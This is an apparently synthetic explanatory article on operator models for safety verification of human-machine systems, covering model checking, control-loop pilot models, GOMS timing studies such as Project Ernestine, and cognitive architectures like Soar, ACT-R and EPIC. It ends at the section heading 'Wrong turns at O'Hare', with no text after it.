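# Models of Human Operators for Checking the Safety of Human-Machine Systems

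## What an operator model is and how a computer checks one

An operator model describes what a person who controls or supervises a machine perceives, knows or does, precisely enough to be used in an analysis. Engineers build such models because pilots, nurses and control-room staff are part of the systems they operate, and many accidents happen only if the machine allows them and a person takes a certain action at a certain moment. Most of the models' content comes from psychology and human factors engineering (the study of how people work with equipment), and computer science provides ways to check the models together with a model of the machine.

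A patient-controlled analgesia pump is a hospital device that gives pain medication within limits that a nurse or technician programs. Bolton and Bass modelled one such pump, the Baxter Ipump, in *Building a Formal Model of a Human-interactive System*, and pointed out that a misprogrammed pump could overdose a patient. Whether a nurse can program the wrong dose depends partly on the pump's keys, its screens, and the entries its software rejects, and partly on which keys the nurse presses, in what order, and what the nurse does when the display looks unfamiliar. Whether a wrong entry then hurts the patient depends on the prescription and the patient's body. A research poster, *Formal Dependability Analysis for Real Time Medical Devices*, accordingly splits the problem into a model that turns the intended prescription into the one entered, a model of the pump's response, and differential equations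 for the spread of the drug through the patient.

Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, require the same three parts in any such analysis: machine, environment and human. The human is the hardest to describe. Engineers can describe the machine because they designed it, and people who know the field can describe the environment, but there are no design documents for a human operator such as a nurse. An analyst also has to study the nurse together with the device the nurse uses, such as an infusion pump. Masci cites a US Food and Drug Administration analysis of infusion pump incidents, which gives evidence that the device's design causes the errors people make in using it.

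### Descriptive, computational and formal models

Wang and Pinto sort operator models into three types. A descriptive model characterises behaviour without producing numbers, usually in ordinary English. A very small example would be "nurses in a hurry tend to skip the confirmation screen". A computational model can be run on a scenario to predict, for example, how long the nurse takes to enter a prescription or which key the nurse presses next. A formal model is a mathematical description from which an analyst can prove that some property holds in every situation the model covers.

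The notations overlap, and an analyst can often run a formal model as well as reason about it. Simulation differs from proof in coverage, because it checks only the runs the analyst tries. Even if a thousand simulated nurses program the pump correctly, the next one may program an overdose. Testing the real system leaves the same gap and costs much more. Wang and Pinto cite a prediction that a self-driving car would need to drive billions of miles before anyone could be confident of its safety statistics. Formal verification closes the gap for the model by proving mathematically that it does or does not have a stated property, but the model has to leave out some detail.

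### Model checking a light with two switches

Model checking is the most automated form of formal verification. A program called a model checker searches every state that a model can reach and checks whether the model satisfies a specification, the property the analyst wants to hold. In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu illustrate such a model with a light and two switches. The operator can flip either switch, and the light is on when exactly one switch is up.

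A state is one assignment of values to everything that can vary, and a transition is a permitted step from one state to another. If both switches start down and the light responds at once, a table can list all of the machine's states and transitions.

| State | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Light | Flip switch 1 | Flip switch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | down | down | off | go to B | go to C |
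| B | up | down | on | go to A | go to D |
| C | down | up | on | go to D | go to A |
| D | up | up | off | go to C | go to B |

Analysts usually write specifications in temporal logic, which adds to ordinary logic some symbols for what happens along a path, a path being a sequence of states. G means "at every state of the path" and F "at some future state". In the branching variety, A in front means "on all paths" and E "on some path". "The light is never on while both switches are up" becomes

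AG ¬(Switch1 = up ∧ Switch2 = up ∧ Light = on)

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". This is a safety property: something shall not happen. To check it, the program can start from A, add every state one flip away (B and C), then every state one flip from those (D), and stop when nothing new turns up. None of the four states breaks the rule, so the property holds however long anyone plays with the switches.

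A reachability property concerns what remains possible:

AG EF (Light = on)

In words, the property is that from every state the operator can reach, there is some way to get the light on. The checker can work backwards from the states where the light is on, B and C, by adding every state with a transition into that set. This adds A and D, so the set now contains every state in the table and the property holds.

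A guest who has used only switch 1 may falsely believe that the light is on whenever switch 1 is up, written AG (Switch1 = up ⇒ Light = on), where ⇒ means "implies". The checker reports a violation and returns a counterexample, which is a step-by-step path to the violation. The path starts in state A. Flipping switch 1 leads to B, where the belief still holds, and then flipping switch 2 leads to D, where switch 1 is up but the light is off. An engineer can replay the path to see what went wrong, which is much of the method's practical appeal.

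Some counterexamples never end. Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman (2021), in *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation*, contrast safety properties with liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually. Suppose the model also allows moments when nobody touches a switch. Then "the light eventually comes on" is false, and the counterexample is a loop in which the system stays in state A forever. The wiring hasn't changed, but the property fails because the model allows the operator never to touch a switch.

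The same formulas can be used to check real devices. Bolton and colleagues describe how Campos and Harrison checked the interface of a medical syringe pump with 54 interface states. For each pair of different states X and Y, they generated the property AG (X ⇒ EF Y), which means that there is always some route from X to Y. That makes 2,862 formulas, counting both directions, and all of them held. Every screen therefore has a way back, though the check does not show whether a nurse would find it.

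### Theorem proving

Theorem proving uses deduction instead of search. The analyst states axioms and rules of inference, then builds a proof using a proof assistant, a program that checks the steps and fills in routine ones. For example, an analyst might want to prove that a light with any number of switches, each of which toggles it, is on exactly when an odd number of switches are up. At the start, all the switches are down and the light is off, so the claim is true. Each flip changes the number of raised switches by one and toggles the light, so the claim stays true. This proof works for any number of switches without listing the states, but the analyst has to think of the claim first. Bolton and colleagues note that theorem proving takes considerable effort from highly trained experts and that, because a person guides the proof, it is less likely to reveal a problem that the person did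 not anticipate.

### State explosion

Search is difficult because the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the system, a problem called state explosion. A set of n on-off switches has 2ⁿ arrangements, so ten switches have 1,024, thirty have about a billion, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. A model of the operator can multiply the number of states further. If a nurse can be at any of twenty points in a procedure, the combined model of nurse and pump has up to twenty times as many states as the pump alone.

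Many model checkers can still handle very large models because they do not list states one by one. A symbolic model checker represents sets of states as logical formulas and works on the formulas. Pakonen and colleagues checked a model of a nuclear safety system with 8.85 × 10⁴⁵ reachable states in about a second per property. Another of their models had only 1.75 × 10²⁰ states, yet some of its properties took over a minute, so the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. Bounded model checking is often faster still, but it examines only paths up to a chosen length and so gives a weaker guarantee. The oldest way to reduce the number of states is to leave details out of the model. For example, where a controller compares a temperature with a limit, the analyst may keep only one value below the limit and one above.

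### What a proof is about

Because a model leaves things out, a proof about it may not hold for the real system. If the model is wrong, Bolton and colleagues warn, the analysis may report problems the real system does not have or miss ones it does. Pakonen and colleagues list ways this can happen even for a machine with full documentation. They verify the logic diagram, not the compiled program. The list of requirements may be incomplete. The analyst may also make mistakes in the model and the property that hide each other, so that an incorrect property holds for an incorrect model.

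The problem is worse for the operator because there is no diagram to compare the model with. A proof that "the nurse" never causes an overdose applies only to the rules written to represent a nurse. Observation and experiment are needed to find out how far it applies to the people on a ward.

### The operator who may press anything

An analyst can avoid mistaken assumptions about people by making almost none. In the weakest operator model, the person has no goals, memory or training and may press any button, or none, at any time. The analyst leaves the operator's controls as free inputs, and the model checker tries every combination.

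The Finnish nuclear industry has used something very close to this since 2008. VTT, a state-owned research company, checks the logic of instrumentation and control systems, which read a plant's sensors and command its valves and pumps. VTT does not model the plant, so the inputs can take any value at each step (Pakonen, *Oops! Examples of I&C design issues detected with model checking*, 2021). By 2021 the work had uncovered 66 confirmed design issues. Improper or ill-timed operator behaviour was a primary cause of 18 of them (Pakonen, *Model-checking I&C logics*, 2021). By 2025 the total, including rail projects, had passed 100, and many of the issues were in designs that had already been rigorously tested (Pakonen, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics*, doctoral thesis, 2025).

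One of these faults concerned redundant channels of a safety system. When an operator inhibits a channel by turning a switch, the logic signals the other channels to stay in service, but the signal arrives one processing cycle later. If operators turn several switches in the same cycle, the signals arrive too late and those channels all go out of service together. Pakonen gives the violated property as G ¬(INH_1 ∧ INH_2), "channels 1 and 2 are never both inhibited". The checker took 1.9 seconds to find a path that violates it. Pakonen adds that operators are not supposed to turn several switches at once.

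Other cases involve more ordinary operator actions. Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking*, updated in May 2026, describes an operator who presses and holds "acknowledge" before an alarm has sounded. When the alarm condition then arises, the alarm stays silent, even after the operator releases the button. In another case, a quick series of back-and-forth commands leaves a "done" signal permanently on. Checking the property AG EF ¬DONE, which has the same form as the reachability property for the light, revealed this fault.

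Test engineers tend to miss such paths because they write tests for what the system is meant to do and many of the faults depend on timing to the millisecond. The Finnish nuclear regulator made a similar point in *Practical applications of model checking in the Finnish nuclear industry* (Pakonen, Tahvonen and colleagues, 2017), that a test field or plant simulator can try only a limited set of signal and timing combinations. Because of the findings, the company that operates the Loviisa plant had the plant's reactor trip and power control systems modified.

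There is also a logical reason to start with so crude a model. The checker tries every sequence of actions that the modelled controls allow, including whatever a real operator would do with them. So if a "never" property holds for an operator who may press anything, it holds for every real operator who uses only those controls. It may fail if someone does something outside the model, such as pulling out a cable that the model doesn't include. The argument does not carry over to reachability, because the only sequence of keys that leads out of an awkward screen may be one that no actual person would try.

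The drawback is false alarms. The checker does not account for how sensible or likely an action is, so a path that requires three absurd acts in the same millisecond counts as a violation just like a path that requires one slip. VTT counted its issues however improbable the scenario, and Pakonen and colleagues say that some may have no practical importance. The analyst can sometimes rework a counterexample into a more believable one, or otherwise restrict what the modelled operator can do. In one example, Pakonen assumed that nobody switches on two control modes at the same instant, and the checker still found a way for both modes to be active.

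But each restriction can hide a real fault. Pakonen describes a safety function that uses a high set point while the temperature is high and should let the operator return to the low one when the temperature is normal. If the operator presses reset while the temperature is still high, the logic later blocks the return to the low set point. Pakonen calls this early reset counterintuitive and questionable, but if an analyst had excluded it for that reason, the check would have wrongly shown the design to be correct.

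### Which safety question

The restrictions in a more realistic operator model therefore need to be justified, and which ones the model needs depends on what the analyst wants to know. To check whether the operator can keep up, the model must include how long tasks take, because a nurse with three alarms sounding has limited time and attention. Some of the most detailed models of this kind are cognitive architectures, programs that embody a general theory of how the mind works. To check whether the operator will understand the machine, the analyst needs a model of what the nurse believes the pump is doing, to compare with what it is doing.

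An analyst can use an operator model to check whether correct behaviour can cause harm, whether mistakes can cause harm, and how likely such harm is. For the first check, the analyst writes the procedure as a task model, a hierarchy of goals and actions, and searches for a path on which the nurse follows every step and the patient still gets the wrong dose. The second check uses a similar search, but the nurse may now skip a step, repeat one or press the wrong key. The third check adds probabilities. A single wrong digit and four unrelated slips in a row may both end in an overdose, and a hospital that can afford to fix only one of them needs their probabilities to choose.

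## 1940s to 1993: the operator as a controller and as a timed information processor

The earliest mathematical operator models dealt with whether a person can act quickly enough. A pilot who corrects an aircraft's attitude too late can make it swing further, and a control-room operator who takes too long to enter a command may find that the plant has already shut down automatically. In the 1940s, engineers first treated the person as a component of a control loop. Psychologists later measured how long people take to choose and to move, and by the 1980s designers could add such times to predict how long a whole task would take.

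### The operator in a control loop

McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, quote a pre-war report by W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan, who thought it almost impossible to analyse a piloted aircraft mathematically, because pilots would change their rules from one machine to the next and there were too many possible rules to analyse. During the Second World War, the English electrical engineer Arnold Tustin tried to model people aiming a power-driven gun. He hoped that the gunner's response to an aiming error would be roughly linear, so that twice the error brought twice the response. The existing theory of servomechanisms, machines that correct their own errors, would then apply to the gunner too. He set aside the part of the response that a linear equation could not reproduce, calling it a "remnant". Later engineers treated it as noise.

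The standard laboratory version is a tracking task. A mark on a screen shows the error, which is the difference between where the machine is and where it should be, and the operator moves a stick to keep the mark on a fixed line. The target moves unpredictably, so the operator can only react to the error.

McRuer and Krendel show recordings of a professional instructor pilot adapting to different machines. When the stick set the speed of the machine's output, the pilot's movements looked like a scaled copy of the error, 0.14 seconds late. When the stick set the acceleration, the pilot responded to how fast the error was changing, and the delay grew to 0.43 seconds. When the stick set the position directly, a less trained person summed the error over time and moved the stick in proportion to the total.

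So people did change their rules from machine to machine, as Crowley and Skan had expected. But they changed them in such a way that person and machine together behaved almost the same each time. The crossover model describes this combined behaviour:

P(jω) · M(jω) = ωc · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

P stands for the person and M for the machine. ω is the frequency of an oscillating error in radians per second (a full cycle is 2π radians), and j is the square root of −1, which lets engineers record a wave's timing as well as its size. The right-hand side contains a gain ωc, an integrator 1/(jω) that adds up corrections over time, and a delay of τ seconds.

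An error that oscillates at frequency ω produces, after one trip around the loop, a correction ωc/ω times as large. The loop therefore removes most of a slow error but hardly responds to a fast one. The crossover frequency, ωc, is the frequency at which the correction is as large as the error.

The correction also has to arrive in time. The integrator already makes it a quarter of a cycle late. If the delay adds another quarter, the error has changed sign by the time the correction arrives, and the correction makes it larger. The loop is stable only if the delay at the crossover frequency is shorter than that second quarter cycle:

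ωc · τ < π/2 ≈ 1.57

Suppose someone steers a remote vehicle with a crossover frequency of 3 rad/s and a total delay of 0.3 seconds. The product is 0.9, so the loop is stable and any swing dies out. If a slow video link adds 0.25 seconds, the product becomes 3 × 0.55 = 1.65, and each swing is larger than the one before. We can also check this by comparing the delay with a quarter of a cycle, which is the longest delay the loop can have before swings grow. At 3 rad/s a cycle takes about 2.1 seconds, so the limit is about 0.52 seconds, which is more than the old delay of 0.3 seconds but less than the new one of 0.55.

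The operator can recover by reacting more gently. With a delay of 0.55 seconds any crossover frequency below about 2.86 rad/s is stable, though only just, and to bring the product back to 0.9 the operator has to come down to about 1.64 rad/s. This costs accuracy. For a target that moves slowly compared with the crossover frequency, McRuer and Krendel derive a rule of thumb:

mean-square error / mean-square target movement ≈ ⅓ (ωi/ωc)²

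Here ωi is the highest frequency in the target's movement. The typical error is inversely proportional to ωc, so the gentler operator's errors are about 1.8 times as large.

The numbers in this example are close to measured ones. McRuer and Krendel report a crossover frequency of 3.25 rad/s with a delay of 0.33 seconds for a stick that controls acceleration, and 4.75 rad/s with 0.18 seconds for one that controls speed. In both cases, the formula implies that only about 0.15 seconds of extra delay would make the loop unstable unless the operator responded less strongly to errors.

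The equation describes how a practised person behaves around the crossover frequency when giving one task full attention. Training, fatigue and motivation change ωc and τ, so an engineer has to measure these values or take them from similar experiments.

### What the optimal control model added

A pilot usually watches several instruments and moves several controls. To apply the crossover model to this situation, an engineer has to work out which loops the pilot is closing and how the pilot adjusts each one. The optimal control model replaces those decisions with a calculation. In *Modified Optimal Control Pilot Model for Computer-Aided Design and Analysis*, Davidson and Schmidt (1992) trace the model to a 1970 paper by Kleinman, Baron and Levison. Its basic assumption, Baron explains in *A Brief Overview of the Theory and Application of the Optimal Control*, is that a motivated and well-trained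 person does nearly as well as human limits allow.

The analyst specifies the operator's limits, which include noisy perception, a delay and imprecise movement. The Kalman filter, a standard statistical procedure, then estimates the state of the aircraft from the noisy observations. The model uses that estimate to compute the control movements that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and squared speeds of movement. The sum includes speed because people avoid jerking the stick.

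Baron reports that the model matched human performance in three basic tracking tasks with nearly the same set of limits, and then in a simulated hover with essentially unchanged values. Baron helped develop the model, but some of the tests were demanding. For the landing of a short-runway aircraft, Kleinman and Killingsworth made their predictions first, then compared them with the test data and found very good agreement. Other researchers kept the estimating part and replaced the control part with a decision rule. Their version predicted how long people monitoring an automatic approach would take to notice a failure, a task in which the pilot does not steer.

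### Choosing and moving

Much of an operator's work consists of separate acts, such as picking a button or reading a number. In the 1950s psychologists described the time these take with information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The Hick-Hyman law gives the time to respond to one of several possible signals:

RT = a + b · H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

RT is the reaction time, pᵢ is the probability of signal i, and a and b are constants that the experimenter fits to the data. If n signals are equally likely, H is log₂ n. Going from four alarm lights to eight therefore adds one bit to H and b seconds to the reaction time, and going from eight to sixteen adds the same amount. If one light accounts for most of the alarms, H is smaller and the operator responds faster on average, but more slowly to the rare alarms than to the common one.

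Fitts' law (1954) covers the movement that follows:

MT = a + b · log₂(2D/W)

MT is the movement time, D the distance to the target and W the target's width. The constants a and b are again fitted values, different from those for reaction time. Doubling the distance or halving the width adds b seconds. A stop button 2 cm wide and 30 cm from the hand has a difficulty of log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, and widening it to 4 cm reduces this to 3.9 bits. Wang and Pinto explain the formula by analogy with a communication channel, with distance as the signal and width as the noise. They add that researchers have extended it to joysticks, eye trackers and helmet-mounted sights, and to errors of movement.

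### The Model Human Processor

Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell combined such results into a single model, the Model Human Processor, in *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction* (1983). It divides the person into perceptual, cognitive and motor processors, each with a cycle time, the time it takes to complete one elementary step. Typical cycle times are 100 milliseconds for perception (range 50 to 200), 70 for cognition (25 to 170) and 70 for movement (30 to 100).

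Pressing a key when a light comes on takes one cycle of each of the three processors, which typically totals about 240 milliseconds but can range from 105 to 470. The typical figure is within the range of delays that McRuer and Krendel measured in tracking, although the two groups of researchers started from different problems. Each processor handles one step at a time, but the three can work in parallel, so a typist can read the next word while still typing the current one.

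### GOMS and a task at a console

Few designers want to describe a task in 70-millisecond steps. Card, Moran and Newell also developed GOMS, which describes a task by its goals, operators, methods and selection rules. "Operators" here means elementary actions such as pressing a key, not the people who perform them. A method is a sequence of actions and smaller goals that achieves a goal, and a selection rule specifies which method to use when there is more than one. For example, a person who wants to change a pump's flow rate might click an arrow repeatedly or type a new value. The selection rule could be to click for a change of one or two steps and type for a larger one.

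*A Guide to GOMS Model Usability* describes the 1980 keystroke-level model as the simplest form of GOMS. It has no explicit goals or rules. The analyst lists the actions and adds up their times. DePaul University's *Constants and Rules for performing a GOMS Keystroke Analysis* gives 0.2 seconds for a keystroke or mouse click (K), 1.1 for pointing with the mouse (P), 0.4 for moving a hand between mouse and keyboard (H) and 1.35 for mental preparation (M). The analyst also adds the computer's response time (R) whenever the person has to wait for it.

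Suppose an operator with one hand on the mouse has to enter a three-digit flow rate at a console.

| Step | Actions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to change the flow rate | M | 1.35 |
| Point at the entry box and click | P + K | 1.30 |
| Move the hand to the keyboard | H | 0.40 |
| Prepare to type the new value | M | 1.35 |
| Type three digits | 3K | 0.60 |
| Prepare to confirm | M | 1.35 |
| Press Enter | K | 0.20 |
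| Total | 3M + P + H + 5K | 6.55 |

If the plant allows five seconds for this change, the analyst can identify the problem before anyone builds the design. However, the result depends on the analyst's judgement, because mental preparation makes up more than 60 per cent of the total and nobody can observe it. An analyst who believes that practised staff press Enter without pausing would remove one M and get 5.2 seconds.

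### Project Ernestine

Adding times also assumes that people do one thing at a time. In the early 1990s, the telephone operators who connected collect and calling-card calls talked, listened, read and typed at the same time. *Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993) timed a sample call at 13 seconds, while a GOMS model that put the same activities one after another gave 17.85 seconds.

They therefore used CPM-GOMS, a version that uses the critical path method from project management. The analyst draws each small step as a box and links it to the steps that must come before it. The longest chain of linked steps, the critical path, determines how long the call takes. Any step off that path has slack, so it can take somewhat longer without delaying the end of the call.

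To read and check a billing code on the screen, for example, the operator decides to look (50 milliseconds), starts an eye movement (50), moves the eyes (180), reads the code (290) and confirms that it is what was expected (50). These steps take 620 milliseconds in total, but the computer takes 430 milliseconds to display the code. If both start together, the operator's eyes are in place after 280 milliseconds, and the operator has to wait another 150 for the code to appear. The operator finishes after 430 + 290 + 50 = 770 milliseconds, and a faster eye movement would not shorten this time.

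New England Telephone was considering a new workstation that looked better in nearly every respect. It removed keystrokes from most types of call, put the common keys closer together and filled the screen 0.88 seconds sooner. Its parent company, NYNEX, estimated that each second off the average call would save 3 million dollars a year. Simply adding up the saved keystrokes and display time gave an expected saving of 4.1 seconds per call, or about 12 million dollars a year.

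Gray and colleagues modeled 15 types of call on both workstations. They based the models of the old workstation on videotapes of experienced operators handling scripted calls. They had never watched an operator use the new one, so they based its models on the manufacturer's specifications. After weighting each type of call by how often it occurred, they predicted that calls would take an average of 0.63 seconds longer on the new workstation.

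NYNEX had already arranged a field trial, separate from the modelling. For four months, 24 operators handled real customers' calls on the new workstation, while 24 colleagues matched by working speed and schedule used the old one. The analysis used 72,390 of the 78,240 calls recorded. After the first month, once the new group had settled in, the new workstation was 0.65 seconds slower per call. That difference would have cost almost 2 million dollars a year, and NYNEX did not buy the new workstation.

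The critical paths showed why. The new workstation displayed a full screen sooner but took 0.57 seconds longer to display the first line, which the operator needed to choose a greeting, so every call began with a longer wait. Operators had made most of the removed keystrokes while the customer was talking, so removing them saved no time. In one calling-card call, the new procedure dropped two keystrokes from the beginning and added one at the end, when the operator was not waiting for anything else, so the call became longer. The key that ends a call had also moved. Operators used to reach for it with the left hand while the right was still typing, but now it was on the right, and they could not reach for it until the right hand had finished.

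The models also explained why the new group stopped improving after the first month of the trial, even though people normally keep getting faster with practice. Gray and colleagues suggest that the operators probably got quicker at finding keys, but that this soon stopped shortening calls because they were spending that time on the customer anyway.

The method was less exact than the agreement between 0.63 and 0.65 seconds suggests. For individual call types, the predicted durations ranged from 63 per cent too long to 49 per cent too short, and eight of the 15 were off by more than 20 per cent. Many of those errors arose because the scripted calls were longer or shorter than typical real ones. The errors largely cancelled when the two workstations were compared, because both models used the same conversation. The models correctly predicted which workstation would be faster for 12 of the 15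 call types. Most notably, they correctly predicted which would be faster overall, when a reasonable calculation and the company's own expectations were wrong.

### Practised people who make few mistakes

Gray and colleagues state that GOMS predicts times well when experts carry out a routine skill and make few errors. The telephone operators handled hundreds of calls a day, and the workstation would not release a call until they had entered all the necessary information. Neither condition holds for a nurse using an unfamiliar pump or a pilot facing a failure for the first time.

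Nuclear engineers still use the approach and have extended it to cover errors. In *Expanding GOMS-HRA from Analog to Digital Human-Machine Interfaces*, Ulrich and Boring describe a method that breaks a control-room task into basic units and gives each one a typical duration and probability of error. The method is used in human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely operators are to fail at a task. In *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis*, Yang, Boring and Park (2025) replace single durations with distributions, since a procedure that takes ten minutes on average may sometimes take twenty. These distributions support HUNTER, a program that simulates human performance in nuclear plants. Boring, Lew and colleagues (2025) have connected HUNTER to a plant simulator.

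An average error rate for a type of action still does not show what a particular operator has misunderstood. In the console example, the keystroke-level model gives 6.55 seconds whether the operator enters the right flow rate or the rate for a different pump, and even if the operator believes the pump is under manual control when it is following an automatic program. The control models do not represent such misunderstandings either. In the crossover model the operator always responds to the true error, and the optimal control model predicts what a person should do, given human limits and the task. Researchers built cognitive architectures such as Soar, ACT-R and EPIC to represent what an operator knows, remembers and fails to notice.

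## 1983 to 2008: cognitive architectures as simulated pilots

In the late 1950s, Herbert Simon and Edward Feigenbaum began work on a program that memorised nonsense syllables and was meant to simulate how people learn them. The program, EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer), told the syllables apart with a branching tree of tests and learned by growing the tree. It predicted how the familiarity, meaningfulness and similarity of syllables affect how fast people learn them. Wang and Pinto count it among the earliest cognitive models.

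EPAM was a theory of one kind of learning, but Allen Newell, one of the three developers of the Model Human Processor, wanted a unified theory of cognition, in which one set of mechanisms would account for remembering, solving problems and acting. A cognitive architecture contains what such a theory assumes all people share, such as how quickly memories fade, and the analyst adds the knowledge needed for a particular job, such as landing an airliner. Architectures appeal to safety analysts because, if the theory is right, the simulation will produce the operator's mistakes without the analyst having to list them in advance. For example, a simulated pilot with too much to remember will forget something.

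### How a production system runs

Soar, ACT-R and EPIC are production systems. They store know-how as rules, each with a condition and an action. Working memory holds what the simulated person currently perceives, remembers and intends. On each cycle the program compares the rules' conditions with working memory, chooses among the rules that match, and carries out the chosen rule's action. The action changes working memory or the outside world, so different rules may match on the next cycle.

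A very small simulated pilot might have three rules:

- If the goal is to land, the aircraft is below 2,000 feet and the landing gear is up, lower the gear.
- If a controller is calling, listen.
- If the gear is down and the landing checklist is not done, start the checklist.

At 1,900 feet on a quiet approach, only the first rule matches. The pilot lowers the gear, which makes the third rule match. If a controller calls at 1,950 feet, the first two rules both match and the program has to choose one. If it chooses to listen and the message replaces "land" in working memory with "find the new runway", the gear rule no longer matches. The gear then stays up until the pilot remembers the old goal, although the program has no rule for forgetting the gear.

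### Soar and missing knowledge

John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created the first version of Soar in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). Newell considered it a candidate for the unified theory, as *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) recounts. Soar treats every task as a search through a problem space, which consists of states and the actions that lead from one state to another. Rules propose actions and state preferences among them. (Soar's literature calls these actions "operators", but they have nothing to do with human operators.)

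Soar's main addition is an account of what happens when no rule determines what to do next. For example, if a controller changes the runway late in the approach, the simulated pilot may have no rule for whether to reprogram the flight computer or lower the flaps first. At this impasse, Soar creates a subgoal to settle the choice and works on it like any other problem, for instance by simulating the result of each action. A process called chunking then turns the answer into a new rule that summarises the reasoning, as *Flexibly Instructable Agents* describes. The next late runway change triggers the rule directly, so the same simulated pilot can hesitate like a novice the first time and respond promptly the second. It can also learn a bad habit if its simulation of the results left something out.

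Forgetting is harder to model in Soar. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) points out that Soar does not limit the number of items in working memory. A simulated pilot who hears six instructions can remember all six unless the analyst adds a mechanism for forgetting.

### ACT-R and forgetting

John Anderson described a predecessor of ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) in 1983, and the first version called ACT-R came out of Carnegie Mellon University in 1993. ACT-R stores facts separately from rules, with each fact, such as "turn left at taxiway B", held as a "chunk". These chunks differ from the rules that Soar learns by chunking. Separate modules handle vision, hand movements and memory, and each can pass only one chunk at a time to the rules.

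Whether the simulated person can recall a chunk depends on its activation. Leiden and Best (2005), in *A Cross-Model Comparison of Human Performance Modeling Tools Applied to Aviation Safety*, describe base-level activation as the most successful part of the theory. Its formula is

B = ln( Σ tⱼ^(−d) )

where tⱼ is the number of seconds since the jth time the person used the fact, and d, normally 0.5, sets the speed of forgetting. Each use adds a term to the sum, and each term shrinks as time passes.

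Suppose a pilot heard a taxi clearance 100 seconds ago and repeated it 10 seconds ago:

B = ln(100^(−0.5) + 10^(−0.5)) = ln(0.100 + 0.316) ≈ −0.88

The repetition supplies about three quarters of the sum. If the pilot then thinks about other things for 100 seconds, the activation falls:

B = ln(200^(−0.5) + 110^(−0.5)) = ln(0.071 + 0.095) ≈ −1.80

Two more formulas turn activation into behaviour. If nothing else affects the chunk, so that its total activation A equals B, they are

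retrieval time = F · e^(−A)

probability of recall = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

F is a scaling constant, τ is the threshold for recall and s is the amount of random noise, typically 0.4. The fall in activation makes retrieval take about 2.5 times as long. The threshold varies from model to model, but with τ = −1.5 the probability of recall drops from 83 to 32 per cent. With Leiden and Best's rule of thumb for F, the two retrieval times are about 0.2 and 0.5 seconds. On a taxiway, the two-in-three chance of forgetting the clearance matters far more than the extra 0.3 seconds. One more repetition ten seconds before the turn would raise the probability of recall to 87 per cent.

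ACT-R can also recall the wrong fact, because a chunk gains activation from being similar to the one the person is looking for. One team of modellers scored the similarity of two numbers by dividing the smaller by the larger and multiplying by 5. When a pilot tries to recall the number 200, a chunk containing 200 gains 5 units of activation and a chunk containing 190 gains 4.75. This difference of 0.25 is smaller than the 0.92 that the clearance in the example lost in 100 seconds without use, so the pilot can recall a wrong number that was used more recently.

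### EPIC and doing two things at once

David Kieras and David Meyer developed EPIC (Executive-Process/Interactive Control) at the University of Michigan in the 1990s. EPIC modelled the eyes, ears, hands and voice in more detail than earlier architectures had. Kieras and Meyer disagreed with ACT-R's developers about why people find it hard to do two tasks at once.

When one signal closely follows another, people respond late to the second. Harold Pashler explained the delay by a bottleneck in the mind, which can choose only one response at a time. ACT-R has such a bottleneck because only one rule can fire in each 50-millisecond cycle. EPIC lets any number of rules fire together, so its delay comes from the limits of the body, such as eyes that can look at only one place at a time, and from the person's strategy for ordering the tasks. If Pashler is right, a pilot choosing a response to one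 alarm cannot yet choose a response to the next, however well the cockpit presents it, whereas practice and a better layout may remove more of the delay if EPIC is right.

ACT-R's developers later took over parts of EPIC's perceptual and motor modules but kept the limit of one rule at a time.

### Tools for cockpits and crews

An airliner has two pilots who talk to each other and to a controller, and modelling each of them in 50-millisecond steps is a lot of work. In 1985 the US Army and NASA began developing MIDAS (Man-machine Integration Design and Analysis System), which simulates the crew, the equipment and the surroundings together. Leiden and Best describe its later version, Air MIDAS, as a collection of good models of separate abilities rather than an attempt at a unified theory like ACT-R. Its memory limits came from the Model Human Processor.

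MIDAS also estimates mental workload, which is roughly the share of a person's mental capacity that current tasks take up. Early theories treated this capacity as a single pool, but Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory divides it into several, by sense (such as seeing and hearing), by stage (perceiving, thinking and acting) and by type of material (spatial and verbal). Tasks interfere most when they draw on the same pool, so a driver can listen to directions more easily than read them. In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, Wickens applied a computational version of the theory to data from simulated driving.

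Air MIDAS has a simpler scheme with four channels: visual, auditory, cognitive and motor. The analyst rates each task from 0 to 7 on every channel, and the simulated pilot can do two tasks together only if no channel's total exceeds 7. Reading a symbol is rated 5.9 on the visual channel and inspecting a display is rated 4.0. The total is 9.9, so one task has to wait. If too many goals are waiting when a more urgent one arrives, the oldest is dropped and never carried out. The ratings are the analyst's judgement, so an overload in the simulation may only mean that the analyst rated a task 5 instead of 4.

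Task networks are coarser still. The Colorado company Micro Analysis & Design developed IMPRINT (Improved Performance Research Integration Tool) for the US Army. The analyst draws whole tasks, such as "lower the gear", as boxes and links each to the tasks that can follow. The program jumps from one event to the next without simulating the thinking in between.

The SEEV model covers only where an operator looks. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value:

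P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + (ex·EX · v·V)

P(A) is the probability of attending to a particular display or window. The capital letters describe the display, and the small letters are weights. S is how strongly the display catches the eye, EF is the effort of looking there, EX (expectancy) is how often its information changes, and V (value) is how much that information matters to the current task. A simple example leaves out S and EF and sets the weights to 1. If the main flight display scores 3 for both expectancy and value, its product is 9. A navigation display that scores 2 for both has a product of 4, and the view outside, in cloud, might have 1 × 2 = 2. Dividing each product by the total of 15 gives 60, 27 and 13 per cent of the pilot's looks.

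### Wrong turns at O'Hare

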